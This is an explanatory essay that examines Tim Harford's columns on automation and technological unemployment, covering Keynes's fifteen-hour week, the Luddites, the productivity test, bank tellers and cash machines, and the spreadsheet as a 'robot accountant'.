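# Tim Harford on automation, jobs and the fear of technological unemployment

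## What is technological unemployment, and why did Harford doubt that robots were causing it?

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Economists have disagreed since the eighteenth century about how often it happens and how long it lasts. Tim Harford, an economist, Financial Times columnist and BBC presenter, has written about the question for more than a decade, usually through episodes in economic history. He set out his position in two columns in August 2015. In one he asked why John Maynard Keynes had been so wrong about working hours, and in the other he argued that robots had so far taken remarkably few jobs.

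Many economists reject the belief that technical progress causes lasting mass unemployment. They call it the Luddite fallacy, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. It treats the amount of work to do as fixed, but when a machine makes one product cheaper, buyers have money left to spend on another, which somebody has to produce. A job is also a bundle of tasks, such as adding a column of figures, and a machine rarely takes over all of them. The labour economist David Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that when a machine takes over some of a job's tasks, the rest generally become more valuable. Harford's argument is based on labour productivity, which is output per hour of human work.

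### Keynes's forecast

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, told his readers that they were suffering from a new disease, technological unemployment, which he thought was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He first gave the essay as a talk in 1928 and published it in October 1930, during a slump. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, points out that Keynes distinguished this disease from the unemployment that slumps cause. But in one sentence near the start of the essay, Keynes blamed the troubles of the day on both labour-saving methods and a banking system that kept interest rates too high, two causes that people have had trouble telling apart ever since.

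Keynes then predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He thought people would by then be able to satisfy their absolute needs, the ones they feel regardless of what their neighbours have, and would prefer to spend their energy on something other than earning. He acknowledged that the desire to feel superior to the neighbours might have no limit.

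Keynes did not expect work to disappear, because he thought most people would be discontented without any. He wanted them to share what was left, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Benjamin Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts the average full-time week in the United States in 1930 at 47 hours, so Keynes's plan would have spread the hours of one American job over three people. When an economy needs less labour, the result can be shorter hours for everyone or no work for some, and Keynes was cheerful about machines because he expected shorter hours.

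### Why the fifteen-hour week never arrived

In *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes's vision* (2015), Harford discussed the fifteen-hour week from Keynes's essay but never used the phrase "technological unemployment". He asked why people with jobs still work such long hours. He judged Keynes half right. Barring a catastrophe, growth would beat Keynes's forecast, but there was still no sign of the three-hour day.

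He offered a noble explanation, that people enjoy their colleagues, the stimulation and the feeling of a job well done, and an ignoble one, that they never tire of outspending each other. Keynes had considered both, but Harford thought Keynes had not taken them seriously enough. Later research suggested that unemployment makes people far more miserable than the lost income would explain. Much of the competition between households also has little to do with showing off. Families want houses in pleasant areas with good schools and easy access to employers, but the supply of such houses is limited, and a general rise in incomes does not create more of them.

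Harford took a subtler explanation from Gary Becker and Luis Rayo's *Why Keynes underestimated consumption and overestimated leisure for the long run* (2008). Keynes may have modelled the future on the leisured rich of the 1920s, who lived on income from capital. A Bloomsbury gentleman lost no income by spending the afternoon at his club, whereas an equally rich New York law partner who bills by the hour loses an afternoon's fees. Higher hourly pay therefore lets people afford more time off, but also means that each hour off costs them more. In a passage quoted in an Econlib review, Becker and Rayo fault Keynes for assuming that the first effect would be stronger.

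Harford drew on research by Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, who used time diaries to track American leisure from 1965 to 2005. *The Increase in Leisure Inequality* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2008) found that men had gained about five hours a week and women three, nearly all of it before 1985. After 1985 men with college degrees lost six hours a week, while men who had not finished high school gained eight. Harford concentrated on the overworked graduates, and suggested that they were competing with their colleagues for top jobs that paid more and more. The gains of the less educated men bear more directly on technological unemployment, because Aguiar and Hurst attribute two thirds of them to changes in employment status. Some of the leisure Keynes promised did arrive, but much of it went to men who no longer had jobs, and the time diaries do not show that machines were responsible.

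Harford's verdict on Keynes's income forecast is somewhat overstated. Friedman estimates that US output per head was on track in 2015 for an eightfold rise, which would reach the top of Keynes's range but not exceed it. Nicholas Crafts's *The 15-Hour Week* (2021) puts British income per head in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level. Median US family income grew more slowly than US output per head. Friedman extrapolates its growth from 1947 to 2012 and gets a multiple of about three and a half over a century, which is below Keynes's lower figure.

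That matters for the hours forecast too. The American working week kept shrinking after 1930, reached just under 39 hours in 1970, and then stopped shrinking. A taste for work or for outdoing the neighbours cannot easily explain a halt in the 1970s, since people presumably had those tastes in 1950. But median family income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by only 0.3 per cent a year afterwards. Friedman concludes that most families never received the affluence that was supposed to give them more leisure. This fits the timing better than most of Harford's explanations do, although Harford also connected the long hours of the elite with rising inequality. Crafts adds that people took much of their leisure in retirement. A British man of 20 could expect 58 per cent more lifetime hours of leisure and housework in 2011 than in 1931, mostly because he could expect a far longer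 retirement.

### A fear that keeps coming back

Harford opened his second column, *The myth of the robot job-ocalypse* (2015), with a quotation from an issue of Time magazine from the first weeks of John F. Kennedy's presidency. According to the quotation, which would have suited a politician in 2015, new industries had once hired "far more people than those they put out of business", but many of the new industries of the time did not.

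Harford joined sentences that are several paragraphs apart in Time's *The Automation Jobless*, without distorting them. The article reported that chemical firms had cut production jobs by 3 per cent since 1956 while raising output by 27 per cent, and that 50 people at the Census Bureau had done tabulations that took 4,100 statisticians in 1950. But the journalists were writing in a recession, with 5.4 million Americans out of work, and they admitted that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to the slump from those lost to automation. According to Time, many businessmen expected a good recovery to provide all the employment needed, while labour experts feared a growing core of permanently unemployed people.

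The worry was strong enough for President Lyndon Johnson to appoint a national commission in 1964. Its members concluded, in a line Autor quotes, that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and that unemployment depended mainly on the general level of demand. They still took the disruption seriously enough to recommend a guaranteed minimum income for families, with the government as employer of last resort for the hard-core jobless.

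In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth trace the same argument back to the eighteenth century. In 1767, James Steuart argued that machines would cause unemployment only if they arrived very suddenly, and then only temporarily. Five years later, Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see sawmills that would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race".

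David Ricardo changed his mind about whether machinery could reduce the demand for labour. In 1817, as Skidelsky recounts in *Will the population become redundant?*, Ricardo imagined machinery that let the same workers make four times as many stockings when buyers wanted only twice as many. Half the stocking-makers would lose their jobs, but their employers would still have their capital and would use it to hire people to make something else. By 1821 he had realised that the employers might spend the capital on machines instead, leaving less to pay wages. He concluded that machinery could make part of the population "redundant", though he expected higher profits and saving to restore the demand for labour in the long run.

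Later economists mostly sided with the earlier Ricardo, and by the end of the nineteenth century they had largely stopped discussing the matter. Knut Wicksell took it up again in 1901 and concluded that great inventions reduced some workers to beggary at first, but that wages would rise as capital accumulated. During the Depression some economists were gloomier. In 1935 the American labour economist Ewan Clague predicted that industry would go on displacing workers faster than it could reabsorb them. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines". Mokyr and colleagues side with her, finding that technological unemployment did not occur on a large scale in the Industrial Revolution, and that weak demand may better explain the joblessness that people blamed on technology after the crash of 2007–09. They also observe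 that the worry has often surfaced when growth is slowing.

This evidence supports Harford's suspicion that people blame robots for damage done by bankers and politicians. It cannot show that the next alarm will also be false, so the more valuable part of his column is a test that anyone can run on current figures.

### The productivity test

Robots produce output without any hours of human labour, so if firms were replacing people with robots on a large scale, output per human hour should jump. In a factory where 100 people make 1,000 chairs an hour, each worker accounts for 10 chairs an hour. If robots replace half of the workers and output stays the same, each remaining worker accounts for 20.

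Harford found no such jump in productivity. US labour productivity had grown by 2.8 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, fast enough to double in 25 years. Growth then slumped for a generation, picked up in the late 1990s and slowed again. British productivity was low by the standards of the other large rich economies and had been falling further behind since 2007. Harford wrote that the worst disappointment of the age was "the stubborn failure of the robots to take our jobs". James Surowiecki, whom the website UnHerd quoted in 2017, similarly argued that the rise of the robots and an era of permanently slow growth cannot both come true. Great advances in technology also do not guarantee fast productivity growth. *Fish and microchips* (2016), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, noted that computing power had risen about a trillionfold since the mid-1950s, while US total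 factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) had not even doubled.

Slow productivity growth counts against the idea that robots are replacing workers on a large scale, but a surge in productivity would not by itself prove that they were putting people out of work. Productivity grew fastest from 1948 to 1973, and those years brought what Harford calls "mass affluence rather than mass joblessness".

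Harford's second piece of evidence is weaker. He cited Autor for the "striking statistic" that private investment in computers and software in the United States had been falling almost continuously for 15 years, when an invasion of robots should have made it surge. But Autor's series measures investment as a share of GDP, which can fall in a growing economy even if the amount invested does not. The share was 3.5 per cent in early 2014, a level last seen in 1995. Computing had also become much cheaper, so each dollar bought more of it. Autor used the series more narrowly, to question whether computers had begun to replace professionals and managers, and he attributed the decline mainly to the aftereffects of the dot-com boom.

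### What the test can miss

Ryan Avent, a journalist who wrote about automation for The Economist, disputed the reasoning behind the test. He argued in an essay at Evonomics that displaced workers have bills to pay, so they look for other work rather than leave the labour force, often competing with many people of modest skills. Suppose that 50 people work in factories and produce £20 of output an hour each, while 50 work in cafés and produce £10. The average is £15. Robots then replace 25 of the factory workers without changing factory output. If the 25 stay unemployed, output per hour worked rises to £20. If they all find café work and produce £10 each, the average rises only to £17.50. If the cafés are so crowded that each newcomer adds just £4, it rises to £16.

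Job losses can therefore be much harder to detect than Harford's test assumes. Some evidence suggests that workers did move in this way. The share of US employment in middle-skill occupations fell from 60 per cent in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012, and Autor has a "strong hunch" that people who lost such work crowded into low-paid manual jobs after 2000, where wages then fell. He warns that Chinese imports and two financial busts also had effects in those years. Because everybody in this account ends up employed, it supports the claim that machines can push people into worse jobs, but not the claim Harford was denying, that they were causing mass unemployment.

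Errors in measuring productivity would do even less to support the pessimists' case. According to a summary on the blog Afflictor, Harford suggested in another column that the usual measures of productivity might be failing. Statisticians may well undercount the value of free or rapidly improving digital services, but they count hours and jobs separately, so an error in measuring output would not hide millions of people out of work. Autor saw no long-run rise in the unemployment rate.

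The argument about weak demand is harder to dismiss. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and Skidelsky argues that unless they find new ones quickly, the fall in spending can outweigh the gains from cheaper production. A series of short disruptions could then add up to long-term unemployment. The reply at Bank Underground is that the robots' owners will spend their income, invest it or save it, and that the financial system can lend any savings to others who will invest. This is persuasive when the financial system is turning savings into investment, but much less so for the years after 2008.

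Weak demand also leaves plenty of cheap labour available, which removes the reason to automate. Harford thought this had happened after the recession, with managers hiring people and putting off buying machines. In *Ok Computer*, a newsletter written around 2019, Avent accepted that cheap labour discourages automation but suspected that earlier automation had helped to make the labour cheap. Both accounts predict slow productivity growth, so productivity figures cannot show which is right.

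Avent's other objection concerns time. If a reliable self-driving lorry went on sale tomorrow, haulage firms would not replace their fleets at once, because new lorries are expensive and early buyers run risks. But drivers would lose bargaining power, and their pay and conditions could deteriorate for years while they all still had jobs. Neither the unemployment rate nor output per hour would reveal the cause. Harford allowed for this sort of harm, accepting that the future might differ from the recent past and that even if the robots were not taking jobs, "they are certainly shuffling them around".

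## What does Harford think the Luddites got right?

Harford thinks the Luddites were right that machines would devalue their skills. By his account, they were skilled workers worried about their own trades, and they never believed that machines would abolish work in general. When he first made this case in 2015, he saw the remedy as adapting to change. By 2023 he was writing about taxes, monopolies and political power.

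### The uprising of 1811 to 1817

The Luddites came from several textile trades, and their grievances differed. The framework knitters, many of them in Nottinghamshire, made sturdy stockings in one piece. Their employers had found a way to make "cut-ups", stockings stitched from two pieces of cloth, with machines and less skilled workers. The Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor explains in *The real risk of AI* (2026), an interview with Caitlin Allen, that the knitters complained these fell apart after a few wearings. In Yorkshire most Luddites were croppers, who finished woollen cloth. They had been among the most prosperous and independent artisans, according to Everything Everywhere's *The Luddites*. Shearing frames and gig mills could do their work faster and more cheaply.

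In April 1812 about 150 Luddites attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, near Huddersfield. Harford retold the story in August 2023 in an episode of his podcast *Cautionary Tales*. Cartwright, expecting trouble, had fortified the mill with marksmen, eighteen-inch metal spikes and barrels of sulphuric acid. The defenders fatally shot two attackers. One was John Booth, a 19-year-old apprentice, whose captors allegedly tortured him for the names of his comrades before he died.

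Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence over Lord Byron's opposition, according to an article in the New Statesman. The government sent more than 10,000 troops against the Luddites during the war with Napoleon, and the authorities executed some Luddites at York. Harford has written that the men punished there had attacked "spinning and weaving machines", but this is not quite accurate for the croppers, who objected to machines for finishing cloth.

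### Four views of automation

Harford wrote *Man v machine (again)* in York in March 2015, and Gulf News reprinted the column as *The 'robo-workers' will not be taking away all jobs*. He was answering *New Luddite Fears Are Misplaced*, in which the biographer Walter Isaacson argued that people who expected technology to create unemployment had been wrong. Isaacson wrote that the Industrial Revolution increased the number of people in work, even in the fabric and clothing industries.

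Harford agreed with Isaacson about total employment. He suggested that the washing machine, which freed housewives to take paid jobs, might be the least appreciated job-creating invention. But he called Isaacson's target a straw man. The Luddites believed that machines were shifting economic power in the textile industry from skilled craftsmen to factory owners and low-skilled labourers. Formal unions did not yet exist, and Harford borrowed the historian Eric Hobsbawm's description of machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Isaacson and the Luddites could both be right, because a mill owner who replaces one skilled cropper with two badly paid machine-minders raises employment in the industry but ruins the cropper.

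Harford then set out four views of what robots might do. One is that business will continue as usual, because people have adapted to dramatic technological change for 300 years and still have jobs and are far richer. Another is that robots will bring a radical break and leave many people unable to earn a living wage. There would be plenty of money, but it would go to the owners of the machines and perhaps, through taxes, to the government. The state would then have to decide who got what. Harford thought this was probably not imminent but would not rule it out by 2050.

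In what Harford called the neo-Luddite view, technology may leave the total number of jobs unchanged but do real damage by changing which skills employers want. The remaining possibility is that technological change is too slow. Productivity had not jumped, and Harford also saw little sign of the surge in jobs designing, building and installing machines that should come before a robot takeover. He accepted the weak productivity figures, whereas Afflictor's summary of the column describes him as doubting the measures.

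Harford judged the neo-Luddite view plausible for the near future. His main evidence was that median incomes in the United States had been stagnant for decades, which he attributed more to technological change than to globalisation or the decline of collective bargaining. He gave no evidence for that ranking, and it is harder to defend given his own remarks about productivity. If new technology was barely raising output per hour, it is not obvious that it was also the main reason pay stagnated. The best way to reconcile the two is Avent's argument that displaced workers crowd into low-productivity jobs.

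### From adapting to bargaining

In 2015 Harford wrote that if the neo-Luddites were right, the challenge was "simply to adapt". He was less relaxed in a June 2023 column, which the Irish Times reprinted as *What neo-Luddites get right*. It opens with Byron sarcastically telling the House of Lords in 1812 that the workmen, "in the blindness of their ignorance", imagined themselves "sacrificed to improvements in mechanism". Byron supported the Luddites, and Harford agreed with him that higher productivity had come at their expense.

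Harford restated his view that technology does not create mass unemployment but can destroy livelihoods, have unintended consequences and concentrate power in a few hands. He noted that he had once proposed calling this view "neo-Luddite", but true technophobes had long since taken the name. He emphasized power more than he had in 2015. He discussed cash machines and spreadsheets, which changed jobs without abolishing them, and also the barcode. It made shopping quicker and cheaper, but it also shifted power within the trade, both between corner shops and big chains and between shops and the firms that supplied them. A corner shop can therefore go under even if no machine does any of the shopkeeper's work.

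Harford's favourite Luddite is Booth, who argued before the attack that the new machinery might be "man's chief blessing instead of his curse" if society were differently constituted. Harford took this to mean that the benefits of a technology depend partly on the society that develops and uses it. He found a modern version of this idea in *Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that technical progress can make most people better off but that nothing guarantees it will do so quickly, or at all.

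The policies he listed were taxes and subsidies to favour the right kind of technology, regulation to protect workers' rights, and antitrust action to break up monopolies. Following Acemoglu and Johnson, he added that such policies would fail without countervailing power, meaning organised groups strong enough to stand up to monopolists and billionaires. He did not say how to build such groups, and he admitted that merely stating the task showed how hard it would be.

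### How long did workers wait?

Harford quoted the book's claim that the early textile factories made a few people very rich but "did not raise worker incomes for almost a hundred years". Economic historians usually date the stagnation of British wages to a shorter period, from about 1790 to 1840. They call it Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. A period of almost a hundred years ending around 1840 would have to begin in the middle of the eighteenth century, before the first large cotton mills opened.

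Wages may not have been completely flat even then. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review* (2024), quotes a 2020 paper in which Crafts estimated that real wages rose by about 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820, or only about 0.2 per cent a year. That nearly kept pace with output per worker, which rose by about 16 per cent. Profits rose from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, but this came mostly out of landlords' share, and labour's share changed little.

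On these figures, workers as a whole gained little mainly because labour productivity grew slowly, by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the six decades after 1770. Crafts called this a story of "paradoxically slow productivity growth", which seems closer to Harford's complaint that change is too slow than to his neo-Luddite view. However, the wage comparison stops in 1820, two decades before the pause is usually said to end, so it does not show how workers fared in those last two decades.

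National averages also don't show what happened to particular trades, which is what the Luddites cared about. In a later paper, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) acknowledge that historians disagree about wages across the whole economy but call the collapse in weaving "incontrovertible". Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819, near the bottom of that fall, that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". Those years also included a long war and a post-war slump, so machines may not explain the whole fall in wages.

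The error about the hundred years therefore does less harm to Harford's argument than one might expect. He used the quotation to say that prosperity came too late for the textile workers who lost good jobs, which is still true if it took fifty years. Booth would have been 47 in 1840 if he had lived.

### Could society have chosen differently?

Smith criticizes *Power and Progress* on other grounds too. He accepts that a technology's effects depend on how people use it, but regards this as close to a truism. His main objection is to Acemoglu and Johnson's idea that entrepreneurs have a "menu of technologies" and can choose inventions that give workers new tasks over ones that replace them. He found no example in the book of a union or government pushing a company onto a different technological path for the benefit of workers.

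He also doubts that anyone can tell the two kinds of invention apart in advance. Some of the world's leading experts thought AI would replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed. A review in the TLS, *Things can only get better?*, also argues that people can diagnose a technology's effects after it arrives but can rarely predict them. Smith would rather raise workers' share of income afterwards, through wage subsidies and stronger bargaining institutions.

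This is a serious problem for Harford's proposal to use taxes and subsidies to favour the right kind of technology, because officials would have to know which kind that was. It does not affect his proposals on workers' rights and monopolies, which require no such forecast. Another of Smith's arguments helps Harford. Smith points out that Chinese garment workers used the descendants of Britain's textile machines while their wages soared, and concludes that the machines cannot have held down British wages. But Booth thought that whether machinery impoverished workers depended on the society, and China in the 1990s was very different from Yorkshire in 1812.

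The political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) defended the book in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon*, focusing on power and deliberately setting aside the historical details and the economists' debate about automation. Smith had complained that Acemoglu and Johnson count persuasion as a form of power, so that anyone who wins an argument counts as powerful. Farrell replied that some people are systematically more likely to be heard because they have money, connections or a role in making decisions. People who grow rich from a new technology gain influence, which they can use to shape later technologies.

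If Farrell is right, a society cannot pursue growth first and share out the gains later, because by then the winners will have more say over how they are shared. He quotes a Glasgow weaver from the book, who complained that political economists cared more about the "aggregate accumulation of wealth and power" than about how it was spread.

Smith replied in *The poverty of anti-tech thought* (2026) that he still thought it a mistake to call persuasion power, and that Americans embraced the big technology companies because they liked the products. But he agreed that it was reasonable to worry about rich people using money to subvert democracy, and conceded that he had neglected digital surveillance, including the monitoring of workers. The dispute over the word "power" matters little to Harford's case, which needs only the weaker claim that laws protecting workers rarely pass unless somebody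 strong wants them. Smith's wage subsidies, which he would fund by taxing income from capital, would need the same kind of support.

### Shoddy goods and a say over the machines

Harford returned to the Luddites in 2026, when he talked to O'Connor on *Cautionary Tales* about her book *We Are Not Machines*. They discussed which professions were most at risk from AI and what workers could do about it. They also discussed a complaint missing from his two columns, that machines can flood a market with inferior products at a fraction of the price.

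O'Connor developed the comparison in her interview with Allen. Translation agencies now often run subtitles through AI and ask a translator to tidy up the result in half the time and for half the price. She cites a Swedish study of one television show, which found that its subtitles became worse on every measure of quality after the change. Viewers may not notice, since most do not speak the original language. This is mixed evidence that the Luddites were right. O'Connor accepts that mechanisation let many more people own a change of clothes, even though it produced bad stockings. Buyers who could not afford the good stockings had little reason to side with the knitters.

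Her other theme is control. In Sweden, employers must negotiate with workers before they introduce technology that changes a job. Miners there negotiated matters such as where to put the control room for self-driving trucks, and they were fairly content with the result. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won the right to decide when to use it, on terms that stop studios from using it to cut their pay.

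These cases partly answer Smith's challenge. The workers changed how employers used the technology, as the framework knitters had wanted to, though they did not change what engineers invented. The writers bargained early, while the technology was still much worse at writing than they were, and their union negotiated with all the studios at once. Even so, O'Connor notes that many people do not think the strike was good for the industry as a whole, and that a lot of production has since left Los Angeles for cheaper places, though the strikes were only one reason.

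## What happened to jobs when cash machines, spreadsheets and robots arrived?

In his 2023 column on the Luddites, Harford presented the cash machine and the spreadsheet as technologies that had remade jobs without destroying them. American bank tellers kept their jobs for decades after the first cash machines appeared, but their numbers have since fallen by about a third. The spreadsheet did destroy jobs, though it probably helped to create others.

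### Why tellers survived the cash machine

The usual account of the tellers comes from James Bessen, who studies technology and work at Boston University. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches were now cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, to whom they could sell profitable services.

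On these figures, the new branches did not fully make up for the teller jobs lost at each branch. Suppose a city starts with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each, 2,000 in all. Afterwards it has 143 branches with 13 tellers each, or 1,859, a fall of 7 per cent. To keep all 2,000 jobs, the banks would have had to open 54 new branches rather than 43.

Yet the national number of tellers rose by 9 per cent, from 485,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000, according to figures quoted on the blog The Gipster (2013). Branches outside the cities may account for some of the difference, and the two sets of figures cover slightly different years.

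David Autor tells a more dramatic version, in which teller numbers doubled from a quarter of a million to half a million in the 45 years after the cash machine arrived. The writer Calum Chace objects in *The ATM automation meme* that 40 per cent more branches with a third fewer tellers in each cannot produce a doubling. If the 1985 figure is right, nearly all the doubling had happened by then, when cash machines were still fairly scarce. Bessen dates their rapid spread to the mid-1990s.

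Chace's main objection is that banks opened branches because the law changed, not because of cash machines. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 removed many restrictions on branching across state lines, and most of the growth in branches came after it. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, adds that many states relaxed their own rules during the 1980s and 1990s. Bessen accepts part of this, saying in remarks quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* that banks wanted more branches "in part because of deregulation".

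The timing doesn't show how large that part was, because the new law and the rapid spread of cash machines came within a few years of each other. Chace also points to Britain, where retail banking employment stayed at around 350,000 between 1997 and 2013. That count includes many people who never worked behind a counter, so it is a poor guide to the number of tellers.

In the imaginary city, though, cash machines reduced the number of teller jobs either way. If the banks would have stayed at 100 branches without the machines, the machines eliminated 141 jobs. If deregulation would have brought 143 branches anyway, each with 20 tellers, the city would have had 2,860 tellers, so the machines eliminated about 1,000 jobs. Bessen's urban figures therefore show that new branches can make up for most of the labour a machine saves, but they do not support his stronger claim that the cash machine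 increased the demand for tellers.

### When automation adds jobs

Bessen's better example is weaving. During the nineteenth century, power looms and later improvements removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Output therefore had to rise more than fiftyfold before employers needed more weavers, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. Weavers' wages also rose sharply compared with other workers' in the late nineteenth century, because the skills they still needed, such as minding several looms at once, had become more valuable.

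Whether sales grow enough depends largely on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that labour is the only cost, that a machine saves one per cent of it, and that competition lowers the price by one per cent as a result. Employers then need more labour if the elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1. With an elasticity of 2, for example, sales rise by 2 per cent and employers need about one per cent more labour, while with an elasticity of 0.5 they need about half a per cent less.

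In practice the elasticity has to be higher, because a cloth-maker also has to pay for cotton and looms. If labour is half of the cost, saving one per cent of labour cuts the price by half a per cent, so the elasticity has to exceed 2 for jobs to grow. Sales can also grow for reasons other than price, such as a larger or richer population, so the looms may not have caused all of the fiftyfold rise in cloth.

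Demand eventually becomes less elastic. Bessen noted in a 2016 article that this happened with cloth, after which further improvements in technology reduced the number of weavers. People who own one shirt will buy several more if shirts become cheap, but once their wardrobes are full they probably will not. Steady improvement in the same technology can therefore add jobs for decades and then remove them.

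The argument also applies only to partial automation. If machines take over every task in a job, extra demand won't help the people who used to do it. That has been rare. Of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one that automation had eliminated, the elevator operator.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. In the simulation, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5 but by only 0.7 points when it is 4, although AI does about a third of the work in both cases. Firms put the AI workers into new positions when they can expand, and use them to replace people when they cannot. These results depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast, but they suggest that an elasticity somewhat above 1 may not be enough to protect workers.

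### What happened to tellers next

In a 2023 column that The Irish Times reprinted, Harford joked that the cash machine did not make tellers redundant but "freed them to cross-sell sub-prime mortgages". His serious point was that a job can survive automation but change in ways that harm customers. He did not name Bessen there or in his BBC articles on spreadsheets and robots, but the joke matches Bessen's description of tellers as part of a "relationship banking team". Bessen treated selling as a more valuable skill than counting cash.

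He offered no evidence that tellers sold many such mortgages. According to the official description of their work, tellers may recommend a loan or a certificate of deposit, but they refer interested customers to a colleague.

By 2023 the first half of his sentence was also out of date. In *Tellers*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, about 36 per cent below the figure quoted for 2002. It expects another 44,700 to disappear by 2035, a decline of 13 per cent. Data USA's *Tellers*, which uses a different count, shows a fall from about 398,000 in 2014 to 248,000 in 2024.

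The writer David Oks argued in 2026 that mobile banking reduced the number of teller jobs, which the cash machine had not done. The Bureau's explanation supports him. For years, the Bureau says, new branches drove the growth in teller jobs, but the number of branches is now falling as customers deposit cheques with their phones and bank online. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which gave banks a reason to open more, but that saving is little help when banking apps leave fewer customers wanting a branch.

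Bessen's framework can accommodate this. In 2016 he distinguished automation, in which a machine does part of the work of making a product, from technology that makes the product obsolete, as the car did to the carriage, and from self-service, which passes the work to the customer. Mobile banking does some of each. But this makes tellers a weaker example for reassuring other workers. Their experience with cash machines was a poor guide to how a different technology would later affect them, and nobody could have learned that from the employment figures for 2004.

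Banks could manage the whole decline in teller jobs by leaving some vacancies unfilled, rather than dismissing tellers in large numbers. The Bureau expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other work, while the occupation shrinks by about 4,500 jobs a year. People hoping to become tellers would still find fewer jobs available.

### The robot accountant

Harford developed his account of automation around the spreadsheet. In a 2018 column, excerpted in Climateer Invest's *What does a robot accountant look like?* (2018), he answered readers who wanted to tax robots. One had suggested that if a robot displaced five people who earned £20,000 each, the government should treat it as having an income of £100,000. Harford thought the proposal was wrong in an instructive way and blamed himself for it: "I set a trap every time I talk about 'robots' and 'jobs'."

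A spreadsheet was originally a two-page spread in a paper ledger. Clerks filled in the rows and columns by hand and carried the totals from several sheets into a larger one, so changing a single figure could mean hours of work. In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, watched a lecturer make such corrections on a blackboard and thought that a computer should do them. He and his friend Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, which went on sale in October 1979. Its first registered owner was an accountant, Allen Sneider, who appears in a Planet Money programme about the software. The presenter said that it did in seconds what had taken a person a whole day (WFAE, 2015).

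Harford argued that if a robot accountant exists, it is the spreadsheet. Planet Money calculated that in the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch, the United States lost 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks but gained 600,000 for other kinds of accountant. Memex's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* quotes the explanation that accountancy "had become cheaper and more powerful, so people demanded more of it". Bessen made the same argument about cloth.

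Harford returned to the subject in 2019 in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, where he wrote that software had removed the repetitive parts of accountancy and left work that needed more judgement. He considered this the important point, rather than whether 600,000 was more than 400,000. The software also made possible new jobs in finance for people who test numerical scenarios. Because no single machine had replaced a particular worker, a tax on displaced wages would require officials to decide how many clerks each copy of Excel had replaced, and whether to give its owner credit for the accounting jobs gained.

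This is a good argument against the readers' tax and a fair description of how the work changed, but the job figures are weaker evidence than Harford suggested. In 2019 he described the loss of 400,000 clerks as the difference between 1980 and "today", although the calculation was already four years old. The American economy also grew a great deal over that period and would have needed more accountants even without spreadsheets. Harford wrote that spreadsheets put hundreds of thousands of clerks "out of work", but a loss of 400,000 jobs over 35 years averages about 11,000 a year, and many of those jobs could have disappeared as people retired.

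Few of the bookkeeping clerks are likely to have moved into the new accounting jobs, because accountants usually need a degree and the clerks usually do not have one. Bessen found the same pattern across the economy. Occupations that used computers more grew faster, by an average of 1.7 per cent a year, but largely at the expense of other occupations in the same industry. The net gain was only 0.45 per cent a year, and he warned that computers might not have caused it. Low-wage occupations tended to lose jobs while high-wage ones gained them. Bessen summarised this as people using machines to replace other people. That describes the accountants and clerks rather well, and it is closer to Harford's neo-Luddite view than the cheerful version of the spreadsheet story is.

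### Robots, and people who take orders from computers

Harford had already written about physical robots in *Fifty Things That Made the Modern Economy*, his 2017 book and BBC series. The robots episode, first broadcast that March (BBC, *50 Things That Made the Modern Economy*, 2017), starts their history in 1961, when General Motors installed Unimate, a one-armed machine used for jobs such as welding. For decades factories kept robots away from people, partly for safety and partly because the robots needed tightly controlled surroundings.

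Newer robots could share a workplace with people. *Rise of the robots*, Harford's BBC article based on the episode, describes Baxter, which could learn tasks from the people it worked with and had cartoon eyes to show them where it was about to move. Amazon had 45,000 Kiva robots, which carried whole shelves to workers, who picked out the goods. Harford wrote that these robots could improve efficiency up to fourfold. Bessen had visited a similar warehouse near Boston, where each robot did the work of one and a half people. Yet managers in the industry told him they were struggling to hire enough workers with the right skills.

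Harford then discussed what Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both at MIT at the time, call the "great decoupling". Higher productivity used to bring more jobs and higher wages, but in the United States, they argue, productivity has kept improving since about 2000 while jobs and wages have lagged behind. Some economists blamed robots and AI. Harford reported this explanation without endorsing it, and mentioned a rival one, that economies were suffering from a chronic lack of demand.

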